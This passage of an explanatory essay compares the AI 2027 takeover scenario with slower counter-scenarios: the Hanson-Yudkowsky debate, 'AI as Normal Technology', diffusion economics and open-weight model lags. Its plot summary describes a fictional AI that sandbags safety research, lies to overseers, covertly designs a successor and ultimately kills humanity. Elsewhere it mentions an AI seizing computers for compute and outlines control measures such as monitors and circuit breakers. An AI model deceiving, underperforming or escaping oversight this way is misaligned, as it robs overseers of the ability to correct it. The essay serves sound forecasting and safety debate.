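# Counter-scenarios to fast AI takeover: slow diffusion, defensive technology and gradual change

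## What are counter-scenarios, and what story do they answer?

A counter-scenario is an account of the future with artificial intelligence (AI) offered as an alternative to a story of fast AI takeover, in which AI systems quickly gain control of the world against human wishes. Counter-scenarios include dated narratives, economic models and general theories of how technologies change societies. Several of the ideas behind them are years old, but since 2025 much of the argument has been about one text, AI 2027. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group in California, published it on April 3, 2025. Its authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, the blogger Scott Alexander, and the researchers Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. US Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

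### The plot of AI 2027

The story in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is about OpenBrain, a fictional American company; DeepCent, its Chinese rival; and the series of AI models OpenBrain builds, from Agent-1 to Agent-5. It goes roughly like this.

1. In 2025 companies begin to sell AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own. The agents bungle everyday errands but already save programmers hours of work. OpenBrain concentrates on models that help with AI research itself. By early 2026 Agent-1 has raised the speed of the company's algorithmic progress (the search for better training methods) by half, so that one week now yields what used to take a week and a half.

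2. In mid-2026 China's leaders start to pool the country's AI researchers and computers. In February 2027 their spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. DeepCent is about two months behind by late summer, and OpenBrain and the White House treat any pause as a gift to China.

3. In March 2027 Agent-3 matches the best human coders, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. Algorithmic progress is then only four times as fast as it would be with humans alone, because experiments need computing power and each extra coder adds less than the last. But the copies also help to train better models. By June the company makes a year of progress every month. In September, with Agent-4, it makes a year of progress every week.

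4. Agent-4 turns out to be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its makers tried to instil. Training rewarded it for success and for seeming honest, and it intends to build a successor that serves its own ends. The evidence is circumstantial. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, for instance, the copies get better at some safety research, as though they had been putting effort into doing it badly. A whistleblower leaks a memo to the New York Times in October 2027, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model.

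5. In the "race" ending the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, and by December 2027 OpenBrain has superintelligence: AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Officials come to depend on its advice and give it a growing role in the military and in new robot factories, which turn out a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In 2029 the United States and China make peace and replace their AIs with a jointly designed one. The treaty is a sham, a bargain between two misaligned systems. In mid-2030 the new AI releases a dozen biological weapons and kills almost everyone.

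6. In the "slowdown" ending the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain at first keeps Agent-4 running, but it cuts the link between the copies, questions them separately, catches them in contradictory lies and only then shuts the model down. It then builds weaker models that reason in readable English, while the President merges the computing power of rival American companies into the project. An aligned superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and strikes a deal with China's AI, which is still misaligned. Around 2030 a world government forms under US control. Most people live well, though a very small circle controls the AIs.

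The authors wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful path from the same premises. They recommend neither ending. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland recalled that they had also tried to write a good ending in which solving alignment takes more than two or three months of slowing down, but gave up because they could not make the geopolitics believable.

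### What "best guess" meant

The authors did not exactly expect superintelligence in 2027, though many readers thought they did because they called the scenario their best guess. They started from the present, asked what would happen next, wrote that period and asked again, then threw the draft away and started over. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. This procedure produces a plausible path rather than the middle of the range of possible dates.

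The modal year is the single most likely year for an event, while the median is the date by which the event has a 50 percent chance of having happened. Someone might give 2027 a 15 percent chance, more than any other year, and still spread most of the remaining probability over the 2030s. The AI Futures Project team later added a note to the *AI 2027* website saying that 2027 had been its modal year and that its medians were somewhat later. According to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), when *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested that readers think of the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, which would leave about a one in five chance of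 events moving at least that quickly. The team has revised its dates several times since, as the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains.

MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that speaks only for its author, explains why the median would fall after the mode. A war over Taiwan or a strict new law could delay AI by far more than any lucky breakthrough could speed it up. A story made up of the most plausible next steps leaves out such shocks, so it has too few delays. The author therefore predicted, in 2025, that people would look back on AI 2027 as too fast.

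### Five terms

Strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, just as well, but faster and more cheaply. A company that had it could hand the work of a whole research department, including deciding what to study, to copies running in a datacenter. The definition comes from a piece by Lifland and colleagues, who don't all think of strong AGI in the same way. Two of them, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, regard it as a joint property of a system and its surroundings, one that a laboratory could not reach simply by making its models larger.

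In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which is then better at that research. In AI 2027, Agent-3 helps build Agent-4, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5. If this loop makes capabilities grow very rapidly, the result is an intelligence explosion.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In the race ending it is fast, taking nine months from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. A slow takeoff would last many years. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the real process could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than their version. The length of takeoff is separate from its start date, so a person can expect strong AGI in 2045 and a takeoff of a few weeks, or strong AGI next year and a takeoff of decades.

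Deployment means making a capability available to users, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027 when it releases a cheaper version of Agent-3 to the public in July 2027. Diffusion is the slower social process by which people, firms and institutions come to use a technology and reorganise around it. For example, in the same scenario, the Department of Defense starts buying more from OpenBrain in late 2026, but its own procurement rules delay the models' integration. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into more stages. A large language model is an invention, an AI code editor is a product built from it, and diffusion begins when individuals use the editor to write their own simple apps.

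### Scenarios, forecasts and frameworks

People who argue about AI 2027 often compare scenarios, forecasts and frameworks, which are different kinds of things. A scenario describes one path in detail. A forecast assigns probabilities to outcomes. A framework makes a claim about causes, such as what speeds a process up or slows it down, and may give no dates.

The AI 2027 website has a narrative scenario and supplements that give probability distributions for when each milestone will arrive. The two are less closely connected than they appear. Lifland told AXRP that the team finished the timelines and takeoff forecasts late, when shifting the plot by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting, so those forecasts mostly explain the team's reasoning. He also said the team thought the particular goals they gave the AIs in the story had perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of being right, but they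 had to choose some goals to write the story.

Adding details to a scenario makes it less likely to come true as a whole. Suppose that a plot has six steps and that each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the ones before it have happened. The whole plot then has about a 26 percent chance (0.8^6), although every step was likely. So a wrong detail is weak evidence against the authors' general view, and a few correct ones do not establish it. Forecasts are easier to score, at least once there are enough of them. Testing a framework means checking whether the causes work as its authors claim, which can take a long time.

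Some of the best-known alternatives to AI 2027 are frameworks rather than scenarios. AI as Normal Technology, an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor published in the same month as AI 2027, contains no dated narrative. It compares AI with electricity and the internet and examines why earlier technologies spread at the pace they did. In a later guide on their site of the same name, they write that the social effects of powerful technologies come from complex interactions between the technology and people, and that the logic of the technology alone is usually a poor guide to those effects. Anyone who believes this has good reason not to write a dated forecast of the 2030s. The lack of dates also makes a direct comparison awkward, because readers can check AI 2027 against events month by month but can't check the essay that way.

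Some counter-scenarios give dates for their events. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has published one that begins in 2025, in which private funding for giant training facilities runs out.

Scenarios can describe what people expect, what they want, or a mix of the two. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that AI 2027 is strictly a prediction, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor reach their long, smooth path partly by including choices they think societies can and should make. The AI 2027 team has since written a slow scenario of its own, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team labels this plan for slowing AI down a recommendation, and it gives no reason to think that AI will be slow if nobody acts.

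### Which step each reply rejects

The race ending depends on a series of developments, and the counter-scenarios are easiest to tell apart by where they first diverge from it.

Some counter-scenarios dispute the takeover story's claim that automating AI research would set off runaway progress. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would lead to superintelligence, because they expect obstacles outside the laboratory, such as a shortage of real-world data, to hold it back. Other writers accept that AI could transform the economy within decades, but they expect the growth to come from automating ordinary work of every kind rather than from AI research that speeds itself up.

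Another group doubts that one project could get far ahead. The usual term in this debate is "locality", and the more local the growth of AI is, the further a single project can pull ahead. In AI 2027, the other American companies start three to nine months behind OpenBrain, and the gap matters more as research speeds up. The economist Robin Hanson has long expected growth to spread across the whole economy instead. MIRI's essayist also rejects the idea of a single project far in the lead, because researchers change employers, talk at parties and publish their results. But rejecting one step of the takeover story does not always change its ending, and in the story this essayist considers most likely, humans still lose control of the Earth in 2028.

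Others doubt that AI would spread quickly through the economy. In AI 2027, superintelligence reaches the public by mid-2028, and robot factories multiply in the same year. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also dispute the research loop, expect the spread to take decades. In the Centre for Future Generations' story, firms find that serious use of AI requires customisation, security reviews and staff training, so the promised transformation comes gradually.

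Defenders are also helpless in the AI Futures Project's race ending. By 2030, nobody can detect the biological weapons in time, few can survive them, and the older AIs that were supposed to monitor the newer ones have long since failed. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answers that defences would improve too.

The last group objects to the sudden end. Writers on gradual disempowerment describe people losing influence through many small handovers to AI, each reasonable at the time, with no seizure of power. AI 2027 includes a similar period. It gives December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of staying in control, and the killing comes two and a half years later. In between, officials take the AI's advice because it is good, and workers accept a generous basic income. An account of gradual disempowerment can keep much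 of this period without the secret plot or the weapons, but people may still end up with no more say over their future than they have in AI 2027 by 2029.

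## Why did Robin Hanson expect growth to spread across the whole economy?

The dispute over how far one AI project could get ahead of the others is much older than AI 2027. In late 2008 Hanson, who teaches economics at George Mason University, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it for several weeks in blog posts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly. Hanson thought the world economy, which now doubles about every 15 years, could one day double every month or so. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a single project would account for most of that growth.

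### One project that improves itself

Yudkowsky treats intelligence as a search for rare good designs among a vast number of useless ones. Evolution produced brains through such a search, and human brains then produced science and machines. In both cases the products improved far more than the searcher did. For example, the engineers who built the first computers had much the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own design would be different, because each improvement would also improve its ability to find more.

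Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, expressed the idea in two equations. If a mind of fixed ability adds improvements at a constant rate m, its output after time t is y = mt, a straight line. If the rate of improvement is proportional to the level already reached, then dy/dt = my, which gives y = e^(mt), the curve of compound interest. Technology already grows roughly exponentially even though the human brains doing the research don't change, so Yudkowsky expected a steeper curve once computers did the research. He thought self-improvement would either stall or accelerate sharply, because a smooth and gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. One reader objected that m can take any value, so the compound-interest equation does not separate slow growth from fast growth.

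Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a jump. One was that an AI could acquire more computing power, by renting it or by breaking into poorly defended computers on the internet. An AI running on a thousand processors might need fifty years to make the changes it had planned. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made it only ten times faster, it would then need five years. He expected the biggest jump when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers. He declined to give dates or speeds, because small irregularities in a loop of self-improvement would have large effects.

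### Tools, leaks and thousands of small insights

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools that help improve one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart foresaw the future of computing in detail years before almost anyone else and had a skilled team, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough,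 because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak because better software helped the team but did not improve the brains writing it.

In another post, Hanson listed conditions that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap widens when earlier wins make later wins easier, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows when firms buy inputs from each other, share standards or find out what their rivals are doing. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on most of this list but disagreed about which conditions would hold for AI. Hanson put most weight on how easily innovations leak to rivals. He argued that humans got far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not copy human inventions, while farmers and industrialists had much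 smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them.

Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to copy knowledge from one AI to another. Two programs with identical code that learned about apples separately would store that knowledge in different forms, and programs with different designs would have even less in common. In 2008 programmers could buy raw data for a new AI system, but not ready-made knowledge to plug into it. He therefore expected an AI's improvements to itself, and the further improvements that grew out of them, to stay where they were made.

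He also argued that an economy of many AIs trading improvements would be little comfort to people. Nobody can upgrade a biological brain with a better algorithm, so humans would be "like a country that no one can invest in". On this argument, humans could lose even if Hanson is right that no single AI project would win.

### Growth modes and the next doubling time

Hanson based his expectations about speed on economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) started from a series by Brad De Long that combined figures for world product, the total output of the world economy, with older population figures. He adjusted the series to newer estimates of prehistoric population and found that three periods of steady exponential growth, which he called modes, describe it reasonably well. In the 2000 version of the paper, the economy doubled about every 224,000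 years under hunting and foraging and about every 909 years under farming. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) gives a doubling time of 15 years for the industrial economy.

The economy's doubling time fell from 224,000 years under foraging to 909 years under farming, a speed-up of about 246 times, and then to 15 years under industry, a speed-up of about 61 times. If the next transition brings a speed-up of similar size, the doubling time will fall to between 22 days (15 years ÷ 246) and three months (15 years ÷ 61).

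This answer depends heavily on the inputs. In the 2000 paper, Hanson fitted the industrial mode with a doubling time of about six years instead of 15, which implied a next doubling time of two weeks or less. In his 1998 summary, he had given a range of one month to four years and said the change might come within 50 years.

Two past transitions are also a very small sample, and the prehistoric figures are rough. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* who had built a statistical model of the same history thought the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might add little to verbal argument. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argues that looking at past cases helps people correct a known bias, such as underestimating how long a project will take, but is not a reliable way to predict the future in general.

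Yudkowsky objected more specifically, asking why the economy should double every month whether the next great invention was a self-improving AI or a set of drugs that each added five IQ points. He found seven years believable for the drugs. Hanson replied that his figure was an overall estimate for whatever came next, and that different inventions might well bring different rates.

### Why a very fast economy need not have one winner

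A doubling time measures how fast the total grows, not who owns it. Suppose two firms double in size every month and one is three months ahead. The leader is eight times as large as its rival (2^3), and it is still eight times as large a year later because both have grown at the same rate.

The result changes if the growth rate itself rises with the level reached, as Yudkowsky expected for an AI doing its own research. For example, if capability y follows dy/dt = my², then y = 1/(m(T − t)), which goes to infinity at time T. Nothing real grows to infinity, but the period before T shows how a constant lead in time can become a growing lead in capability. A leader who stays three months ahead of a follower is 1.25 times as capable twelve months before T, four times as capable one month before, and 14 times as capable one week before.

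Neither calculation includes copying, which would raise the follower's output. But even on Hanson's assumptions, copying would have to get faster to keep the follower close. At today's growth rate, a three-month lead means about 1 percent more output. In an economy that doubles every month, it means eight times as much, so leaks that are fast enough now might be far too slow then.

### The economy of ems

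Hanson worked out his picture in most detail for whole-brain emulation, first in the 2008 debate and then in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. An em is a human brain running as software. To make one, engineers would scan a person's brain in fine detail, build a computer model of its cells and connections, and run it. If the model were accurate enough, it would remember that person's life and could do their job.

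In Hanson's 2008 version of the race to build ems, hardly anyone would pay a trillion dollars for a 1 percent chance of success, but dozens of groups would try once the price fell below a billion. The first success would attract enormous investment to its rivals, and Hanson found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The leading projects would then work on cutting costs. One of them would start selling ems as soon as they cost less than the workers they could replace, because the revenue would be too tempting to forgo.

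Wages would fall because ems can be copied. Suppose, for illustration, that an em engineer costs $2 an hour to run and employers pay $50 an hour for engineering. Anyone with spare hardware can make another copy and keep the difference, and people will keep doing so until competition brings the wage down close to $2. That is the subsistence level for an em, which covers its hardware, energy, cooling and space. Human wages have stayed far above subsistence in rich countries partly because it takes about twenty years to raise and train a new worker.

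Copying also explains why Hanson expected growth to be so fast. Today's factories can make machines quickly, but not the people to work with them. In an em economy, factories would make the computers that the workers run on, so labour and capital would grow together. Hanson expected this economy to double every month or so. He thought the era might last only a year or two by the calendar, though many ems would run about a thousand times faster than a human brain and experience it as more than a millennium.

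Ordinary humans could not compete for work at $2 an hour, but they would start out owning nearly all the land, buildings and company shares. A portfolio that kept pace with an economy doubling every month would grow 4,096-fold in a year (2^12), so even a small one could pay for a comfortable retirement. People with no assets would gain nothing and would need charity or public support. Hanson has suggested that they buy insurance beforehand against the loss of most jobs to machines.

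All of this assumes that ems would keep respecting human property. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, doubted that they would. He pointed out that no single system protects property across the world, and that owners whose skills had become worthless would be easy to rob. He also thought that copying weakened the argument against a single winner. A government could scan a few loyal experts, test the copies thoroughly and run millions of them. The copies would start with the same aims, and the project could restore them from saved versions if those aims drifted. Such a group could keep secrets and act together on a scale that no human organisation has managed.

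Hanson answered that twins quarrel and ideological movements split, and that for-profit projects would choose to scan sane, productive people rather than fanatics. He conceded that an economically powerful Stalin might manage the kind of project Shulman described. Shulman seems to have the stronger argument, because Hanson's case for many winners depends on people leaking secrets and falling out with each other, and a project that can copy and reset its staff can avoid both.

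### What deep learning did to the argument

Hanson expected emulations to come before other kinds of human-level AI. So far, nobody has emulated a human brain, but neural networks trained on large amounts of data have acquired very broad abilities. The argument about wages also applies to these networks, since anyone with the weights and the hardware can copy a trained model. The argument about property applies less well, because a trained model is not a copy of a person who grew up obeying the law.

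Yudkowsky and Hanson have each found support for their side in deep learning. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without using any human games, and within days surpassed the program that had beaten a world champion. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for locality, because one company with a fairly simple design had overtaken centuries of accumulated human knowledge without buying parts from anyone. Hanson replied that Go is a narrow task, and that a system able to do most jobs might need many more parts.

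The later record is mixed as well. AI companies mostly train their own models from data rather than buying pieces of learned knowledge from rivals, much as Yudkowsky predicted. But they use similar designs, and methods spread between them through papers and researchers changing jobs, as Hanson expected. Most of the progress has also come from human teams adding chips and data, and little from AI rewriting itself as Yudkowsky had described. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that deep learning scaled and generalised faster and earlier than his 2008 view implied. He sees this as a further reason to think that runaway self-improvement might begin without an AI far above human level.

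Hanson changed his mind less. In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later. That advice was good only if plenty of time was left. After chatbots became popular, he still thought that a sudden local takeover was unlikely and that such a scenario needed too many unusual assumptions.

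### How far behind are the followers now?

Nobody could measure locality in AI in 2008. It can now be measured at least partly by how long open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on an index of many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, with a score of 337 against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Lags at release show no obvious trend. They were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

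Other measurements give similar or somewhat longer lags. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an average overall lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The gap in cybersecurity skills is wider. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, had found a lag of four to seven months for slightly older open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

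The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for tests they have seen, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

The leading developers of closed models are even closer to one another. As of late October, models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first place on Epoch AI's index, and Google's newest model was tied with another recent Anthropic model (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Having several AIs of similar strength would also matter for defence if some had to guard against others.

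All these lags are within the one-year lead that Hanson allowed the leader of an em race. This is good evidence that knowledge about AI leaks quickly under present conditions. It is much weaker evidence against AI 2027, where the gaps start about as small and become decisive only because research speeds up. Once OpenBrain makes a year of progress every month, a rival three months behind is missing three years of progress at the old rate. Testing Hanson's view properly would require seeing whether followers' lags shrink as research accelerates, and whether research bottlenecks slow the leader down.

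Measurements like these also only cover models that companies have released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The real lead is the public lag plus the time the leader held back its model, minus the time the follower held back its own. For example, if the public lag is three months, and the leader held back its model for four months and the follower for one, the real lead is six months.

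One recent case gives limited evidence of what happens when a company holds a model back. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. It gave access only to selected defenders. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic staff, found that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, also had strong abilities of this kind. So keeping the model from the public did not keep the capability rare for long. But Anthropic had the model before announcing it, so its true lead was longer than the announcement dates suggest.

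Hanson's hypothetical company, UberTool, kept its best tools for its own use, but he thought the profits from selling such tools would tempt real projects to abandon that strategy. AI companies do sell most of what they build, but they can use a new model for their own research for months before outsiders can test it. Comparisons of released models would not show a lead gained this way.

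## Why might AI spread as slowly as earlier technologies?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the rest of the world would change slowly even if one company privately developed far more advanced AI than anyone else. In their view, AI does most of its good and harm when people use it, and reorganising work and institutions around a new technology takes decades. They call AI "normal technology" but do not expect its effects to be small.

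The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on April 15, 2025, about two weeks after AI 2027 came out. They did not write it as a reply to AI 2027, though readers often contrast the two. They later explained on their site, AI as Normal Technology, that the timing was a coincidence and the date had depended on a symposium at the institute. In the essay, they try to describe the median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it.

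### Four stages and their speed limits

The essay divides a technology's progress into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. A better legal research tool that runs on a new language model is an innovation. Adoption happens when the first lawyers decide to try the tool, and diffusion happens as law firms in general come to use it.

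Narayanan and Kapoor worry that herding, the tendency of researchers to crowd into a few popular ideas, could slow invention. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years. But researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the last ten years. The essay also cites Johan Chu and James Evans, who studied more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Herding looks like the weakest of the speed limits, because AI models have improved greatly while keeping the transformer.

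Innovation is slow because a capable model is not yet a reliable product. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work isn't answering exam questions. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, described an AI agent that is 70 percent accurate. If it always succeeds at the same 70 percent of tasks, a firm can give it those tasks and have people do the rest, but if its failures are unpredictable, someone has to check all its work. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguishes the two cases, so the team measured reliability separately, including whether an agent copes with small changes in its surroundings and can tell when it has failed. Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

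Some products also improve only through use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets a car drive in harder conditions and collect better data for the next version. That loop has taken more than two decades, because safety limits how far each round can expand. Second Thoughts concludes that each advance in AI has to wait until people are widely using the previous one. If this is true of most valuable skills, slow adoption also slows invention.

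Adoption takes time because people have to learn a tool and, where mistakes could do serious harm, need evidence that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. More complex models are harder to test for every situation in which they might be used. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms.

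Diffusion, the last stage, requires changes to organisations, laws and habits, and often needs many people to act together. Air traffic control, for instance, still depends on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. Narayanan now calls this stage adaptation. He says it takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software engineering, where workers adopted AI early.

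### Forty years to electrify a factory

In the age of steam, one large engine drove a whole factory through belts and gears. When electricity arrived, factory owners tried replacing only the steam engine with an electric one, which did not work well. Electricity could deliver power wherever a machine needed it, so the machines no longer had to stand where the belts ran. Factories gained most once managers had rearranged the floor around the assembly line, which also meant changes in training, hiring and labour law. According to Narayanan, this took 40 years. He expects similar trouble for companies that buy AI agents as drop-in replacements for workers.

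An International Monetary Fund article, IMF (2025), describes similar delays with other technologies. Steam power required moving workers into factories, and computers required firms to reorganize their administration. The article also attributes the delay to the small size of the sectors that first used steam, because even large gains there hardly affected the economy as a whole.

The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good example, since it helped economists predict the delayed payoff from computers, but he gives equal weight to other episodes. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without any radical new technology, and the computer-driven boom of the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early. The history is therefore much stronger evidence that reorganisation matters than it is for any particular length of delay. Rebuilding a factory also means replacing machinery,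 which takes much longer than changing a firm's software.

Second Thoughts suggests two further reasons why AI might spread faster than electricity did. A flexible enough AI might adapt to an existing job, leaving the firm less to reorganise. And a few bold companies or lightly regulated countries might adopt AI early and outcompete the cautious ones, much as Uber did by disregarding taxi laws.

Narayanan replies to the first point that AI speeds up only part of most jobs. The rest becomes a bottleneck, which limits the whole job however fast the other parts get. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. He estimates that the middle part is perhaps a third of the work. If AI made that third ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, the job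 would take 70 percent of the original time (2/3 + 1/30), so an engineer would get about 1.4 times as much done. Even if AI did that third instantly, the engineer would get only 1.5 times as much done.

But if AI also halved the time the other parts take, the same engineer would get about 2.7 times as much done. Narayanan thinks deciding and delivering are growing as coding shrinks. Someone who expects AI to learn those tasks too would reject his conclusion, even while accepting his account of bottlenecks.

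### Many users, few hours

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40 percent of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The study estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

These figures imply that AI makes an hour of work about 25 percent more productive (0.125 ÷ 0.5 and 0.875 ÷ 3.5 both equal 0.25). The total gain was small because people used AI for so few hours. If the gain per hour stayed the same and AI spread to 20 percent of work hours, productivity would rise by 5 percent. The estimate shows how little people had changed their work by the summer of 2024, but it can't show how fast AI use was growing.

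The same study found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, reaching 40 percent of adults within two years, while the PC reached 20 percent within three. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the comparison means much, because PCs were expensive while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free, and because the figures don't account for how many hours people used either.

They say people who see rapid adoption are confusing deployment with diffusion. In September 2025 they pointed out that OpenAI had offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, for almost a year, yet fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users had used one on any given day. They think adoption feels faster than it is because new AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, even if they usually decide not to. In the 1990s, by contrast,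 people got to know the internet gradually as computers and connections became cheaper.

### Why self-improvement would not remove the bottlenecks

The plot of AI 2027 depends on recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss it in their essay, because they think many of the limits on what AI can do are outside the AI, where it can't get around them by improving its own design. A new medical treatment needs clinical trials, which often involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Much of what firms know is a trade secret or something experienced staff have never written down. Learning which economic policies work may require trying them on real people, and societies restrict such experiments for good reasons.

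The argument is convincing for medicine and anything else that requires other people's cooperation or a long wait, but less so for writing software or finding security flaws, where an AI can often test its work on a computer. In a fast takeover scenario, the AI has to become very good at enough of the tasks it can test this way, and it can leave the slower ones until later.

The AI 2027 team has asked Narayanan and Kapoor what they think the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look much like 2025. They decline to give a scenario for 2035 or 2045. They say that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to prepare for an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They also think that people's choices could lead to radically different futures. And they point to Kokotajlo's own record, since his 2021 essay *What 2026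 Looks Like* was remarkably accurate about the technology but, as he has conceded, mostly wrong about the social effects.

This caution makes it hard to know how long the normal period is supposed to last. Alexander guessed 50 to 100 years, roughly the gap between industrialisation and electrification, but said he could not get the two to commit to a number. He added that even a problem for the next generation is worth preparing for now. People today wish that earlier generations had used antibiotics more sparingly, before so many bacteria became resistant.

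### Control without solved alignment

Slow economic change would not by itself make AI safe. Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about safety, and they say a reader can consistently accept one argument and reject the other.

The safety argument starts from a distinction between intelligence and power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an intelligent AI need not be powerful, and that people can limit the power they give it.

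Control means preventing an AI from causing harm, whatever its goals. Developers can test a system before releasing it, give it access only to what its task requires, and have simpler, more trusted programs monitor it. They can also build in circuit breakers that stop it when it goes outside set limits. Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of control needs no scientific breakthrough and isn't especially hard. They expect the market to favour it, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. They also expect specifying what AI should do and supervising it to make up a growing share of human work.

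They use phishing, in which fraudulent emails are sent to steal passwords, to show why control should not depend on the model's own judgment. An AI asked to write an email cannot easily tell whether the sender is honest, but mail filters and browser warnings protect the recipient whoever wrote the message. For the same reason, they favour resilience, the capacity to withstand harm from any source, over trying to keep AI away from people who would misuse it.

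People may also give up control even if these methods work. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI advisers. An AI that good would be hard to distinguish from artificial general intelligence, and a human who approves nearly all of its advice has mostly nominal control. Narayanan thinks a world in which AIs own and run companies would already be catastrophic for democracy and human dignity, even if the AIs were aligned. He wants laws and politics to prevent it, so his safety case depends on political success as well as engineering.

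### Alexander's objections

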